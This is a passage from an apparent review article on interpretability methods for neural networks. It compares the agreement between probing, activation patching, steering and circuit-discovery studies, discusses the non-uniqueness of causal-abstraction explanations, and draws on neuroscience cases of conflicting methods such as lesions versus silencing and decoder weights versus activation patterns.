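Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that does change a state the model computes from. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of that bit, left the written text unchanged, and gave the model its next move. The model's next state followed from the *edited* bit 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in the other, compared with about 2 per cent after edits of the same kind in random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had not just pushed the model towards a particular answer.

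In one version of this task, a function vector also produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new cases. But at most 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the directions that held the bit. Someone looking only at the outputs might have concluded that the two interventions did the same thing.

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that patching and steering agree for good news but not for bad news. Venkatesh patched activations from prompts such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" into neutral versions. In three small models, patching in good news had the largest effect just over halfway through the layers, while patching in bad news had the largest effect in roughly the first quarter. Steering by adding the good-news direction at the layer identified by patching made the response more positive for 92 to 100 per cent of neutral prompts. Adding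 the bad-news direction at its corresponding layer had a weak effect in the Qwen models and the opposite of the intended effect in Llama.

One possible reason is that Venkatesh chose the layer with the maximum change in a score that is higher for positive words. If "maximum change" means the largest rise, this would pick the wrong layer for bad news, which should lower the score. The agreement about good news is also limited, because Venkatesh steered only at the layers chosen by patching and did not test whether other layers would have worked as well.

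In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) compared patching with classifiers. The models had to complete sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ... to run this morning" with "able" or "unable". Both methods pointed mainly to early and middle layers at the word "so" or "yet", and to somewhat later layers at the last token. The connections they found between components were less stable. Of the 1,000 most important connections, 51 per cent were the same with and without examples in the prompt, and only 33.9 per cent for sentences with negative verbs.

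### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used patching to find the layers that seemed to supply a fact, then edited the parameters in those layers to make the model give a different answer. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that patching had found the right layers. But in 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the patching results did not predict which layer was best to edit.

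An edit can succeed at a layer other than the one patching identifies, even if patching is correct about where a fact comes from. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", and nothing else favours any city. An engineer can make the model answer "Rome" by changing what layer 5 adds, or by making layer 10 add 4 to the logit for "Rome". The second edit works although layer 10 had no part in the original answer. So a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact, and if patching fails to predict which edits work, that is not strong evidence against the patching result.

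### Which disagreements remain

The table lists the direct comparisons, including the one by Cho and Park on models that accept both sound and images.

| Property | Study | Methods | Agreement | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of statements | Marks and Tegmark | Classifier, steering | Partial | Trained weights also correct for noise |
| Truthfulness of answers | Sadeghi and Becker | Classifier, steering | No | Same |
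| Sentiment | Sadeghi and Becker | Classifier, steering | Partial | Result varies with texts and layer |
| Truth when facing a "rival" | *The Truth Was Never Gone* | Classifier, steering | No, at small doses | Model may not use the direction |
| Which instruction to follow | *How Language Models Choose Sides* | Classifier, steering | No | Possibly the correction for noise |
| Correctness of answers | *The Confidence Manifold* | Classifier, steering | Yes | Fitted direction may be near the mean difference |
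| 24 families of concepts | *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* | Model's own final step, steering | Yes | Both depend on how the model reads the activation |
| Whether answers to audio and image differ | Cho and Park | Classifier, steering | No | Signal predicts the difference without causing it |
| Answer the model will choose | Cho and Park | Classifier, steering | Yes | Later layers use the answer directions |
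| Task shown by examples | Shih and colleagues | Patching, steering | No | Vector far longer than the natural change |
| Good news | Venkatesh | Patching, steering | Yes | Steered only where patching had an effect |
| Bad news | Venkatesh | Patching, steering | No | Unclear, perhaps the choice of layer |
| Consequence or contrast | Bhattacharyya and Wein | Classifier, patching | Broadly | Both follow the same words |
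| Facts | Hase and colleagues | Patching, editing | No | An edit can override a fact elsewhere |

Many of the disagreements disappear once we specify exactly what each method measured. For example, the best direction for detecting truthfulness may not be the best one for changing it. Similarly, a layer's natural activation may be insufficient for a task even though adding a very large steering vector at that layer is enough.

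Classifiers and interventions agreed more closely in Cho and Park's study of the answer that a model will choose. Shifting activations along the answer directions changed 89 to 100 of 100 predictions at a layer where a classifier could already decode the answer, but at most three at an earlier layer where it could not. The two methods therefore agreed on both the stage at which the answer forms and the directions that carry it.

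The disagreement about bad news is harder to explain. If patching finds the layer where bad news affects the response, and the mean difference captures what changes there, then adding that difference should make responses more negative. In Llama it made them more positive, so at least one of those assumptions is false. Repeating the patching, using the largest fall in the score to choose the layer, and then steering at every layer would show whether the choice of layer caused this result.

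The best direction for steering sentiment is also unsettled, even though researchers are asking the same question. The direction Sadeghi and Becker found best changed with the layer, the texts, and whether they added the vector or rotated the activation towards it. If each of these settings is equally defensible, there may be no single best direction, only a best one for a given layer, kind of text and way of intervening. A realist could still expect better experiments to identify one direction.

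## Whether more than one explanation fits the same network

Patching and steering usually test one part of a network at a time. Some researchers want to explain a whole behaviour by saying which algorithm the network carries out and which parts carry out each step. Such an explanation is unique only if no other algorithm or choice of parts meets the same criteria.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

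In a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A pair of squares is like a pair of stars, and a square with a circle is like a star with a moon. One algorithm computes whether the left pair matches ($L$) and whether the right pair matches ($R$), then checks whether $L$ and $R$ are equal. If $L$ and $R$ are +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, the answer is the product $LR$.

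An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map, called an alignment map, translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Researchers test an alignment map with interchange interventions, which are patches defined in terms of the algorithm's variables. They run the algorithm and the network on one input, replace the value of a variable such as $L$ in both with its value from a second input, and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of these swaps after which the outputs agree.

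A network that stores $L$ and $R$ in separate coordinates and multiplies them would pass easily. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a less obvious case. Their second system computes $L$ and the final answer directly from the input, so its activation is

$$h = (L,\; LR)$$

and its output is the second coordinate. Nothing reads the first. Patching a new value of $L$ into the first coordinate therefore never changes the output, which agrees with the algorithm's only when the old and new values of $L$ are the same. If matches and mismatches are equally common, the IIA is 50 per cent.

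Another alignment map does much better. Multiplying the two coordinates gives $L \cdot LR = R$, so a researcher can convert $h$ into $(L, R)$, swap $L$, and convert back. In the table, the first input has two mismatched pairs, and the second supplies $L = +1$.

| Step | Patch the first coordinate | Swap $L$ through the map |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the first input | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Translate into $(L, R)$ | | (−1, −1) |
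| Replace $L$ with +1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Translate back | | (1, −1) |
| Network's output | 1 | −1 |
| Algorithm's output | −1 | −1 |

With this map, the IIA is 100 per cent. Translating back multiplies the coordinates again, so changing $L$ also changes the second coordinate, which determines the output. The researcher's map does the multiplication that the algorithm requires. On Geiger and colleagues' account, whether the system carries out the algorithm depends on which maps one allows.

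### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

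Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by looking for ways to label its neurons as logic gates so that the labels in one layer followed from those in the layer before. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

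A neuron can have more than one label because its activation can take many values, while a gate's output is only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible input pairs. It is an OR gate if a researcher counts everything above 0.5 as 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. Now suppose two neurons in the same layer both compute this sum and the next layer reads both. A researcher can label the first OR and the second AND, or the reverse, and both labellings fit all four input pairs.

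In the opposite strategy, Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm. They then repeated both searches on networks of different sizes, with many more candidate algorithms.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of perfect mappings |
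|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The search skipped the densest circuits, so the interpretation counts are too low. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was statistically significant only up to four gates. Perhaps a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity for alternative explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

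These counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. Two circuits may differ only by a connection that contributes nothing, and two mappings may put the same algorithm in different places because the network computes it twice. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. More troublingly, more than one algorithm had a perfect IIA. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not fully resolve this, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the states it leaves out as well as those it includes, though they acknowledge that a pragmatist may not need a unique explanation.

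### Maps that can match almost anything

Méloux and colleagues matched groups of neurons directly to variables. More flexible alignment maps allow even more explanations to fit the same network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations, that for each possible output every layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order.

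If an activation identifies the input, a map can compute every variable in the algorithm from it. After a swap, the map can also compute the algorithm's answer and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. Constructing the map requires complete information about the network and the algorithm, and the proof does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

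Sutter and colleagues trained maps by gradient descent to make the network's output match the algorithm's after each swap. On the task with two pairs, linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network stored $L$ and $R$. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was still above 80 per cent in an untrained network. In practice, however, nonlinear maps did not make the network match every algorithm. For an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer from it, the IIA stayed at about 50 per cent, probably because the maps were too small.

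They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as one in which John gives a book to Mary. The algorithm's only intermediate variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent in untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover untrained models, since they cannot do the task, so the maps must have supplied much of the ability the models lacked. This resembles the concern that probing classifiers can learn a property from their own training examples, but it arises for a method based on interventions, which researchers had hoped would avoid it.

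### What could justify a restriction

One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. In the two-coordinate example, no rotation of the coordinates gives perfect IIA for swaps of $L$, so this restriction excludes the map that did the multiplication. But researchers who assume that networks store information linearly cannot then use the result as evidence that networks store it that way.

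An independent reason for the restriction to linear maps is that each part of a transformer starts by multiplying the activation by a matrix, apart from a normalisation step. It can therefore pick up a linear direction immediately, but needs further computation to get a product of two coordinates. This makes linear maps a good first guess about what the next step uses, though later steps may also use nonlinear functions of the activation.

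Past results with linear maps also provide some support. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with two pairs, no grouping of individual neurons matched the algorithm, but a rotation of the activations did. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly, though most searches had used linear methods, which weakens this evidence. Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, do store variables nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that these networks store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as the size of the vector along that direction.

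Sutter and colleagues also followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start, whereas the linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The researchers think this is a further reason to prefer linear maps but admit that they cannot justify the intuition formally. The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map may also have learned part of the task.

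Another option is to allow any map that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on others, the IIA was low, which suggests that the map had memorised something about the names. This test would rule out many bad maps, but the map in the two-coordinate example would pass it, because multiplying $L$ by $LR$ gives $R$ for every input. Finding the problem there requires patching the first coordinate directly and seeing that the output doesn't change.

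Linear maps can also imitate a variable that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which they do this by linking causally unrelated features. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible maps are more likely to cause this problem, but the simplest maps failed to find meaningful representations in harder tasks. Researchers therefore need to justify any restriction on maps for the network and task in question, and they still have to check that the swap works through a route the network normally uses.

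### Different circuits that do the same job

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, so they use automated searches. A common method starts with all the connections between components and tests them one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with its value from a corrupted prompt and discards the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. If several connections could perform the same function, the order of testing and the exact measurements determine which of them it keeps.

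Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether different circuits necessarily mean different mechanisms. They used prompts of random words such as "A B C D ... A B C", which a model should continue with "D". The rule is the same for common and rare words. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, separately for words from each of four frequency bands and for a mixture of all four. They ran each search three times with new words, which gave 75 circuits.

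Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, as a percentage of all the connections in either. The diagrams alone might suggest that the models have mechanisms specific to rare words. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions, added those found only for one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others.

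| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The supposedly specialised connections helped nearly as much with other bands as with their own. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

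A control experiment makes this more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The connections specific to one rule in those six models did not improve performance on the other, so the test can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

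Some of the other evidence is weaker. They swapped activations between common-word and rare-word prompts and found that the output followed the swapped-in activation as reliably as it did when both prompts came from the same frequency band. But in most of the models they made this comparison at or near the last layer, where the activation at the final token almost determines the output, regardless of how the model computed it. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right 92.1 per cent of the time on more common words, but those found with more common words were right only 71.7 per cent of the time on rarer ones.

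In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections found for a band appeared in all three searches, although circuits from one search were about as accurate on the words used in another. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that one common way of scoring connections gives results that vary greatly from input to input. One search is therefore not enough to tell which connections the model needs and which were kept by chance. Keeping only the connections found in most searches raised accuracy by about 5 points.

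### Seven analytic choices

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but mostly kept the method fixed. Mahale changed the method and kept the words fixed, using GPT-2 Small and the sentences about John and Mary. He is concerned because the EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems reach decisions, and he thinks two competent analysts should be able to give the same account of the same system.

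He varied the search method, the kind of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, and the wording and random sample of the prompts. All the options came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread.

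The claims differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common claim, made in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour was widely spread and mainly in early layers. The next most common, made in 28.5 per cent, was that it was concentrated in a few components in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. When Mahale compared only analyses that used the same metric, the claims still differed in 59.4 per cent of pairs.

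Much of the variation came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, claims differed in 27.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits, so the searches do find something that random selection does not. But between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits led to more consistent claims than the discovered ones. A random circuit with at least 1,000 connections touches every component in the model, so it always leads to the same claim.

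Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a claim is stable enough to file with a regulator. The analyst lists the defensible settings, runs them all, and finds the share $\pi^*$ of analyses that produce the most common claim. For a tolerance $\alpha$, the claim is "filable" if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose ten analyses give "early" five times, "late" three times and "middle" twice. Then $\pi^*$ is 50 per cent, and 31 of the 45 pairs disagree. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, eight of the ten would have to agree. Mahale's 41.1 per cent fails this standard, as does every coarser or finer version of the claim he tried.

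The rule spares a regulator from deciding which settings are correct. However, the result depends on which settings are listed and how often each produces a circuit. For example, one of the four metrics was used in a quarter of Mahale's planned analyses but in about half of those that produced a claim. The rule also measures only stability, so random circuits with 1,000 connections would pass it with a $\pi^*$ of 100 per cent.

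### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale argues that his circuits are not just different versions of one mechanism, because they succeed and fail on different examples. He measures this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two circuits agree about an example, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance given their accuracy. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. His circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but nearly all of that was what chance would produce, and kappa was only 0.015.

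Bayat Makou and colleagues report much higher agreement, 78 to 93 per cent in the four larger models, but they do not correct it for chance. Two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on 82 per cent of examples even if their errors are unrelated. The average accuracies in those four models, from 88 to 96 per cent, would give chance agreement of about 79 to 92 per cent, so the two studies may not conflict on this measure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* bases its case for a single mechanism on the transfer of accuracy between bands and on the control experiment.

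A low kappa does not establish separate mechanisms either. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right 51 per cent of the time, about what guessing between the two names would give. When two circuits cannot do the task, their disagreement is little evidence of how the model does it. Poor accuracy explains only part of the result, since kappa also stayed below 0.05 for circuits that were right 95 per cent of the time. But those circuits made few errors, and two circuits with the same mechanism could still make unrelated errors because of the other connections each includes or leaves out.

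The studies also varied different things, and one check by Bayat Makou and colleagues suggests that this matters. When they set the missing connections to zero instead of using values from corrupted prompts, circuits in the three largest models that had been interchangeable fell to near-chance accuracy. Changing the inputs may therefore mostly yield equivalent circuits, while changing the method may yield circuits that are not equivalent. One could test this by applying the transfer tests only to those of Mahale's circuits that perform the task well. His study covers one model and one task, and as of August 2026 he had planned a replication on a Pythia model but not yet run it.

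### Dictionaries that change with seed and size

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, since the individual directions they find change with the random seed and the dictionary size. A made-up example shows how both kinds of change can happen even if training works perfectly.

Suppose a network represents objects in 10 colours and 10 shapes, and each activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. A dictionary of 20 directions, one for each colour and shape, can rebuild every activation using two directions at a time. A dictionary of 100 directions, one for each combination such as "red square", can do so using only one at a time. Autoencoders are trained to use few directions, so training would favour the 100 combinations if the dictionary were large enough, even though the network built every activation from a colour and a shape.

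With 50 directions, a dictionary could contain the 10 colours, the 10 shapes and 30 of the combinations. If all combinations are equally common, any 30 will do equally well, which gives about $3 \times 10^{25}$ possible dictionaries of this kind. The random seed determines which one the researcher gets. If some combinations are much more common than others, the trained dictionary will tend to include those whatever the seed. This may partly explain why common directions recur in real dictionaries while rarer ones often do not.

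All these dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so reconstruction error cannot show which one matches how the network works. An intervention might, such as replacing the blue vector with the red one in the activations for a blue square and a blue circle. If later layers respond to the change in the same way for both shapes, that is evidence that they process colour separately from shape, and that "red" describes what the network uses better than "red square" does.

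## What neuroscience found when its methods disagreed

Neuroscientists also train classifiers on recorded activity, intervene on small parts of a system, and search for the circuit behind a behaviour. They did so before there were language models to study, and their results sometimes conflicted. Some of the causes cannot arise in an artificial network. An animal is never in exactly the same state twice, nobody can record every neuron in a rat, and an injected drug may spread beyond its target. But a researcher can run a network on the same input any number of times, read every activation, and replace any of them exactly. Disagreements caused by noise or poor access in neuroscience probably would not recur in networks, though other disagreements might.

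### Silencing a region and destroying it

To find out whether an animal needs a brain region for a behaviour, researchers can silence the region briefly or destroy it permanently. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) found that the two methods can seem to give opposite results.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. An earlier study had found that rats kept this skill when tested 5 to 10 days after permanent damage to the motor cortex. But when the researchers injected the motor cortex of five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, the rats performed far worse, even though the drug directly affected a much smaller volume than the earlier lesions had. Even the rat that received the weakest dose was impaired.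 The researchers later destroyed that rat's motor cortex, and ten days after that it performed the skill normally.

Experiments on zebra finches suggested why. In these birds, a region called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song.

| Intervention on Nif | When the birds sang again | Song |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed on both sides (5 birds) | Two days later | Close to normal |
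| Silenced on both sides (5 birds) | Within about 20 minutes | Severely degraded, like a young bird's first attempts |
| Drug injected just above Nif, nearer to HVC (5 birds) | Same session | Normal |

The last row makes it unlikely that the drug had leaked into HVC. Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80 per cent of Nif on that side, HVC's activity dropped immediately, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The songs returned to their old form by the second day, and HVC's activity did by the third. So a lesion and a drug had similar effects at first, and the apparent conflict came from testing the animals at different times. Relearning is unlikely to explain the recovery in rats, because they had no practice between the lesion and the test.

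A made-up example shows how a region can recover without relearning. Suppose an HVC neuron fires when its input reaches 10. It receives 7 from other HVC neurons at the right moments in the song, and always receives 4 from Nif. Without Nif, it receives at most 7 and never fires. If the neuron gradually lowers its threshold to 6, it fires at the right moments again, even without Nif. Otchy and colleagues built a more realistic model on this principle, and it predicted that songs would slow down and break off early before recovering, as they did in the birds.

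They call a region permissive for a behaviour if the region must be active during the behaviour but supplies no essential information for it. A region is instructive if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. In the example, Nif is permissive because its signal is always 4 and so carries no information about when to sing which note.

Neuroscientists did not conclude that lesions are always the better method. Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was unsurprised by the results. He thinks any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening, because the brain operates on several timescales. Lesions can also hide a region's role. *Methods matter* describes two regions that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals recover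 from the loss of either one but have lasting deficits if they lose both, as with the OR gate. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues have since tried to separate instructive and permissive roles using only reversible manipulations.

A language model does not recover over several days after an ablation, because its parameters stay fixed, although backup heads can compensate within a single run. The distinction between permissive and instructive still applies. Yavuz's 12 neurons seem to be permissive for the choice of answer, since they mattered when he set them to zero but not when he gave them their values from another question. In a network, a researcher can establish this immediately by replacing an activation with its usual value. Doing the same in a finch would mean replacing Nif's signal with a constant 4, which is much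 harder than silencing it.

### Where a decoder's signal comes from

Researchers who study brain recordings often train a classifier to distinguish two mental states and then plot its weights on a picture of the brain. Large weights don't reliably show which regions are involved in the task, because the weights also correct for noise. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) showed that channels with no signal can have large weights and channels with a signal can have small ones.

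In one of their examples there are two recording channels. The first averages 1.5 in one mental state and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages zero in both. Within each state the channels vary with covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it gives twice as much weight to the channel that carries no information about the state. Because the covariance is negative, the second channel tends to be low when noise pushes the first one up, so adding twice the second channel to the first cancels some of the noise. The variance within each state falls from 1.02 to 0.42, and the averages remain 3 apart.

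When Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix, they call the result an activation pattern, because it shows how strongly the decoded signal appears in each channel. The full formula, which also covers several decoded signals, is

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

Here the columns of $W$ are the weights for each decoded signal, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the recordings over both states together, and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance of the decoder's outputs. With a single output, this gives the slope one would get by predicting each channel from that output. If the two states are equally common, the difference between their averages adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the variance of the first channel, so

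$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output's variance is also 2.67, and dividing by it gives the pattern (1, 0). This correctly places the signal in the first channel alone.

They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and known signal locations. The patterns correlated with the true locations at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the weights. All the classifiers consistently put large weights in one corner of the grid that contained no signal, so a researcher who checked only whether the finding was stable across datasets would have trusted it.

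Haufe and colleagues ran a different kind of check on a recording from a resting person. They separated out five brain rhythms and looked for a single source inside the head that could produce each one. For each rhythm, one source explained the pattern almost perfectly, but no single source explained the weights well. The best-fitting sources for the weights lay at the very surface of the brain, and would have been in the skull or skin if the search had allowed it.

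Weights are still the right choice for some purposes. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs the most accurate decoder, wherever its weights are, whereas a surgeon who wants to avoid damaging a function needs to know where the signal comes from. Standard software can now convert weights into patterns. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does this for magnetic recordings, and uses only the size of each entry in the pattern because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

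Language models have the same problem, as the comparisons of classifying and steering suggested. Haufe and colleagues count any activity other than the process under study as noise, so recording activations exactly does not remove this noise.

Converting classifier weights into patterns also removes one kind of arbitrariness from the two-coordinate network. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) differ, but all three convert to the pattern (1, 1), which correctly shows that $z$ is present equally in both coordinates. Even a correct pattern does not show what the network uses, though, because the output depends only on the first coordinate.

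Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) criticised the "decoder's dictum", their name for the idea that being able to decode information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) add that decoding models cannot in general be read as models of how the brain processes information. A typical decoder works backwards, inferring the stimulus from the brain's response to it.

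Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein suggest looking for links between what a decoder finds and what the subject does. This check is useful, but a correlation with behaviour doesn't establish causation. In Cho and Park's study of models that accept sound and images, for example, some directions predicted disagreements without causing them. Researchers who study networks can test for causation by intervening on the decoded direction.

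### Seventy teams and one dataset

Different analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same recordings. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risky gains and losses. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions using its usual analysis, and no two teams analyzed the data the same way.

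For one hypothesis, 84.3 per cent of teams reported a significant result. For three others only 5.7 per cent did, and for the remaining five the figure was between 21.4 and 37.1 per cent. If 30 per cent of teams report a significant result, two teams picked at random will disagree about 42 per cent of the time. Team members and other researchers bet on how many teams would report a significant result, and both groups guessed too high.

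Each team also submitted a map of how strong the evidence was at every point in the brain, before applying any cut-off. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had similar maps but still reached different verdicts. About as much disagreement remained when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one cut-off and one set of regions to every map, so differences in those choices alone did not explain it. Teams with smoother maps were more likely to report a significant result. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others. Four of those teams differed because of an identifiable error. They had used a statistical model that failed to separate the response to the size of a gain from general activity during the task.

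Combining the maps supported four hypotheses, including three for which most teams had reported no significant result. To see how this is possible, suppose ten analyses each give a z-score of 1.5, below the usual cut-off of 1.96, and the random errors in any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. One simple way to combine them is

$$z_{\text{combined}} = \frac{\bar z}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}} = \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{0.55}} \approx 2.02$$

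where $\bar z$ is the average score, $n$ the number of analyses and $\rho$ the correlation. All ten analysts would report no significant result, but together their analyses give one. If the errors were identical, $\rho$ would be 1 and combining the analyses would add nothing.

*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that such calculations assume every analysis is correct, and at least four of the teams had made a mistake. A fault in the scans themselves would affect every analysis.

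Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend that researchers share their data, code and full statistical maps, run several analyses of any complex dataset, and test their methods on simulated data where they know the answer. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* also reports substantial variation between teams, in this case teams that analysed brain recordings made with light instead of fMRI.

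Analyses can disagree in this way without noisy data, as Mahale's did on a single network that always gives the same output for the same input. The brain scans also suggest a weakness in his rule, which counts how many analyses support the most common claim. For three of the hypotheses, the most common verdict was "no", although the combined evidence pointed the other way. Researchers who look for circuits could similarly report the measured effect of every connection, including those below the threshold, so that others can combine the measurements. But they would first have to check that the analyses address the same question. All 70 teams tested the same hypotheses, whereas two circuit searches that use different replacement values may measure different things.

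### A system that people already understood

Neuroscientists have no complete account of how a brain works against which to check their findings, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience's methods to a chip that engineers fully understand. The chip was a processor used in early home computers and the Atari games console. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, and they treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

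| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Remove transistors one at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and others stopped only some | Transistors perform simple operations and are not specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few responded strongly to brightness | The five examples shown are not directly related to brightness |
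| Sort transistors by how they are connected | Several types | There is one physical type |
| Use one part's past activity to predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not seem to influence the registers | Influence runs both ways |
| Summarise all activity as six signals | Some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Correct, but this says little about how the chip computes |

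The first row shows how a correct result can mislead. Suppose only Donkey Kong needs to subtract two numbers while it loads. Removing a transistor from the subtraction circuit would then stop Donkey Kong but not the other games. A researcher might call the transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor", although any other program that subtracts would need it too.

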